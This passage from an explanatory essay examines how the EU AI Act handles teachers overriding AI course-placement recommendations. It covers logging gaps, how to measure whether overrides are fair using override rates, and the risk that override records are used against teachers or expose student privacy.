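The Act also does little to help anyone check whether staff override recommendations fairly. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and schools must keep the logs, but the Act does not expressly require a log to show that a teacher rejected a recommendation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the identity of the people who verified the results. It has no similar list for education.

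A company may record overrides anyway, since they are useful for monitoring the system. But if a teacher reads the recommendation in the tool and enters the student's course in the school's own records, the tool's log contains only the recommendation. The school would have to compare the two records to find the overrides.

Even with a complete log, a school has to compare the decisions to judge whether they are fair. Suppose a tool recommends the lower of two mathematics courses for 80 students, half of whom have parents who went to university. Teachers move 12 of the 40 students in that half up to the higher course, but only 4 of the other 40. The override rates are 30% and 10%, even though there may be a good reason for each of the 16 overrides. The gap could be unfair, or the first group could have been closer to the cut-off, so the school would need to compare students with similar scores.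 It would also need records of the 64 students who stayed in the lower course, because it couldn't calculate the rates from a list of overrides alone.

The Omnibus makes some comparisons easier by letting schools, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias in AI systems. But the European Parliament and Council state that this does not oblige schools to look for bias, and the permission may not extend to bias in teachers' own decisions. Article 14 also does not distinguish between holding a student back and moving her up, whereas the Dutch placement rule requires reasons only for keeping the lower advice.

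### Records that could be used against teachers

Teachers have good reason to be wary of such records, because officials could hold an override rate against them, as they reportedly did with i-Ready minutes. A teacher who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but if she overrides a recommendation and the student fails, the log shows that the decision was hers. Many teachers would then find it safer to follow the software, so the record would encourage the over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to prevent.

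Written reasons could also expose students' private information. A teacher who lowers a girl's target because her father is in hospital may not want to record that where other staff or the software company can read it.

The Act gives teachers some protection against being scored on their overrides. The annex also classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, under its employment heading, so a product that scored teachers this way would have to meet the full set of requirements. But the Act allows high-risk systems that meet those requirements, and a principal who counts overrides in an ordinary spreadsheet is probably not using AI.

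In its draft, the European Commission tries to separate checking decisions from judging the people who make them. It exempts a tool that flags unusual grading for a person to investigate, but not one that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while checking their decisions. This distinction is hard to maintain in a school, because the exempt tool tracks each instructor's grading pattern over time, and a head teacher who reads its reports will form a view of the instructor.

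A school can do much of the fairness check without teachers' names. In the example above, the gap is visible only because the school has 80 students to compare. In one class with six students from each group, the same rates would mean about two overrides in one group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The school could therefore combine the classes, remove teachers' names and look at individual decisions only if the gap lasts for several years. This would miss a single unfair teacher in a large school. In a small primary school with one final-year teacher, removing her name would not hide her identity, so several small schools would have to combine their records.
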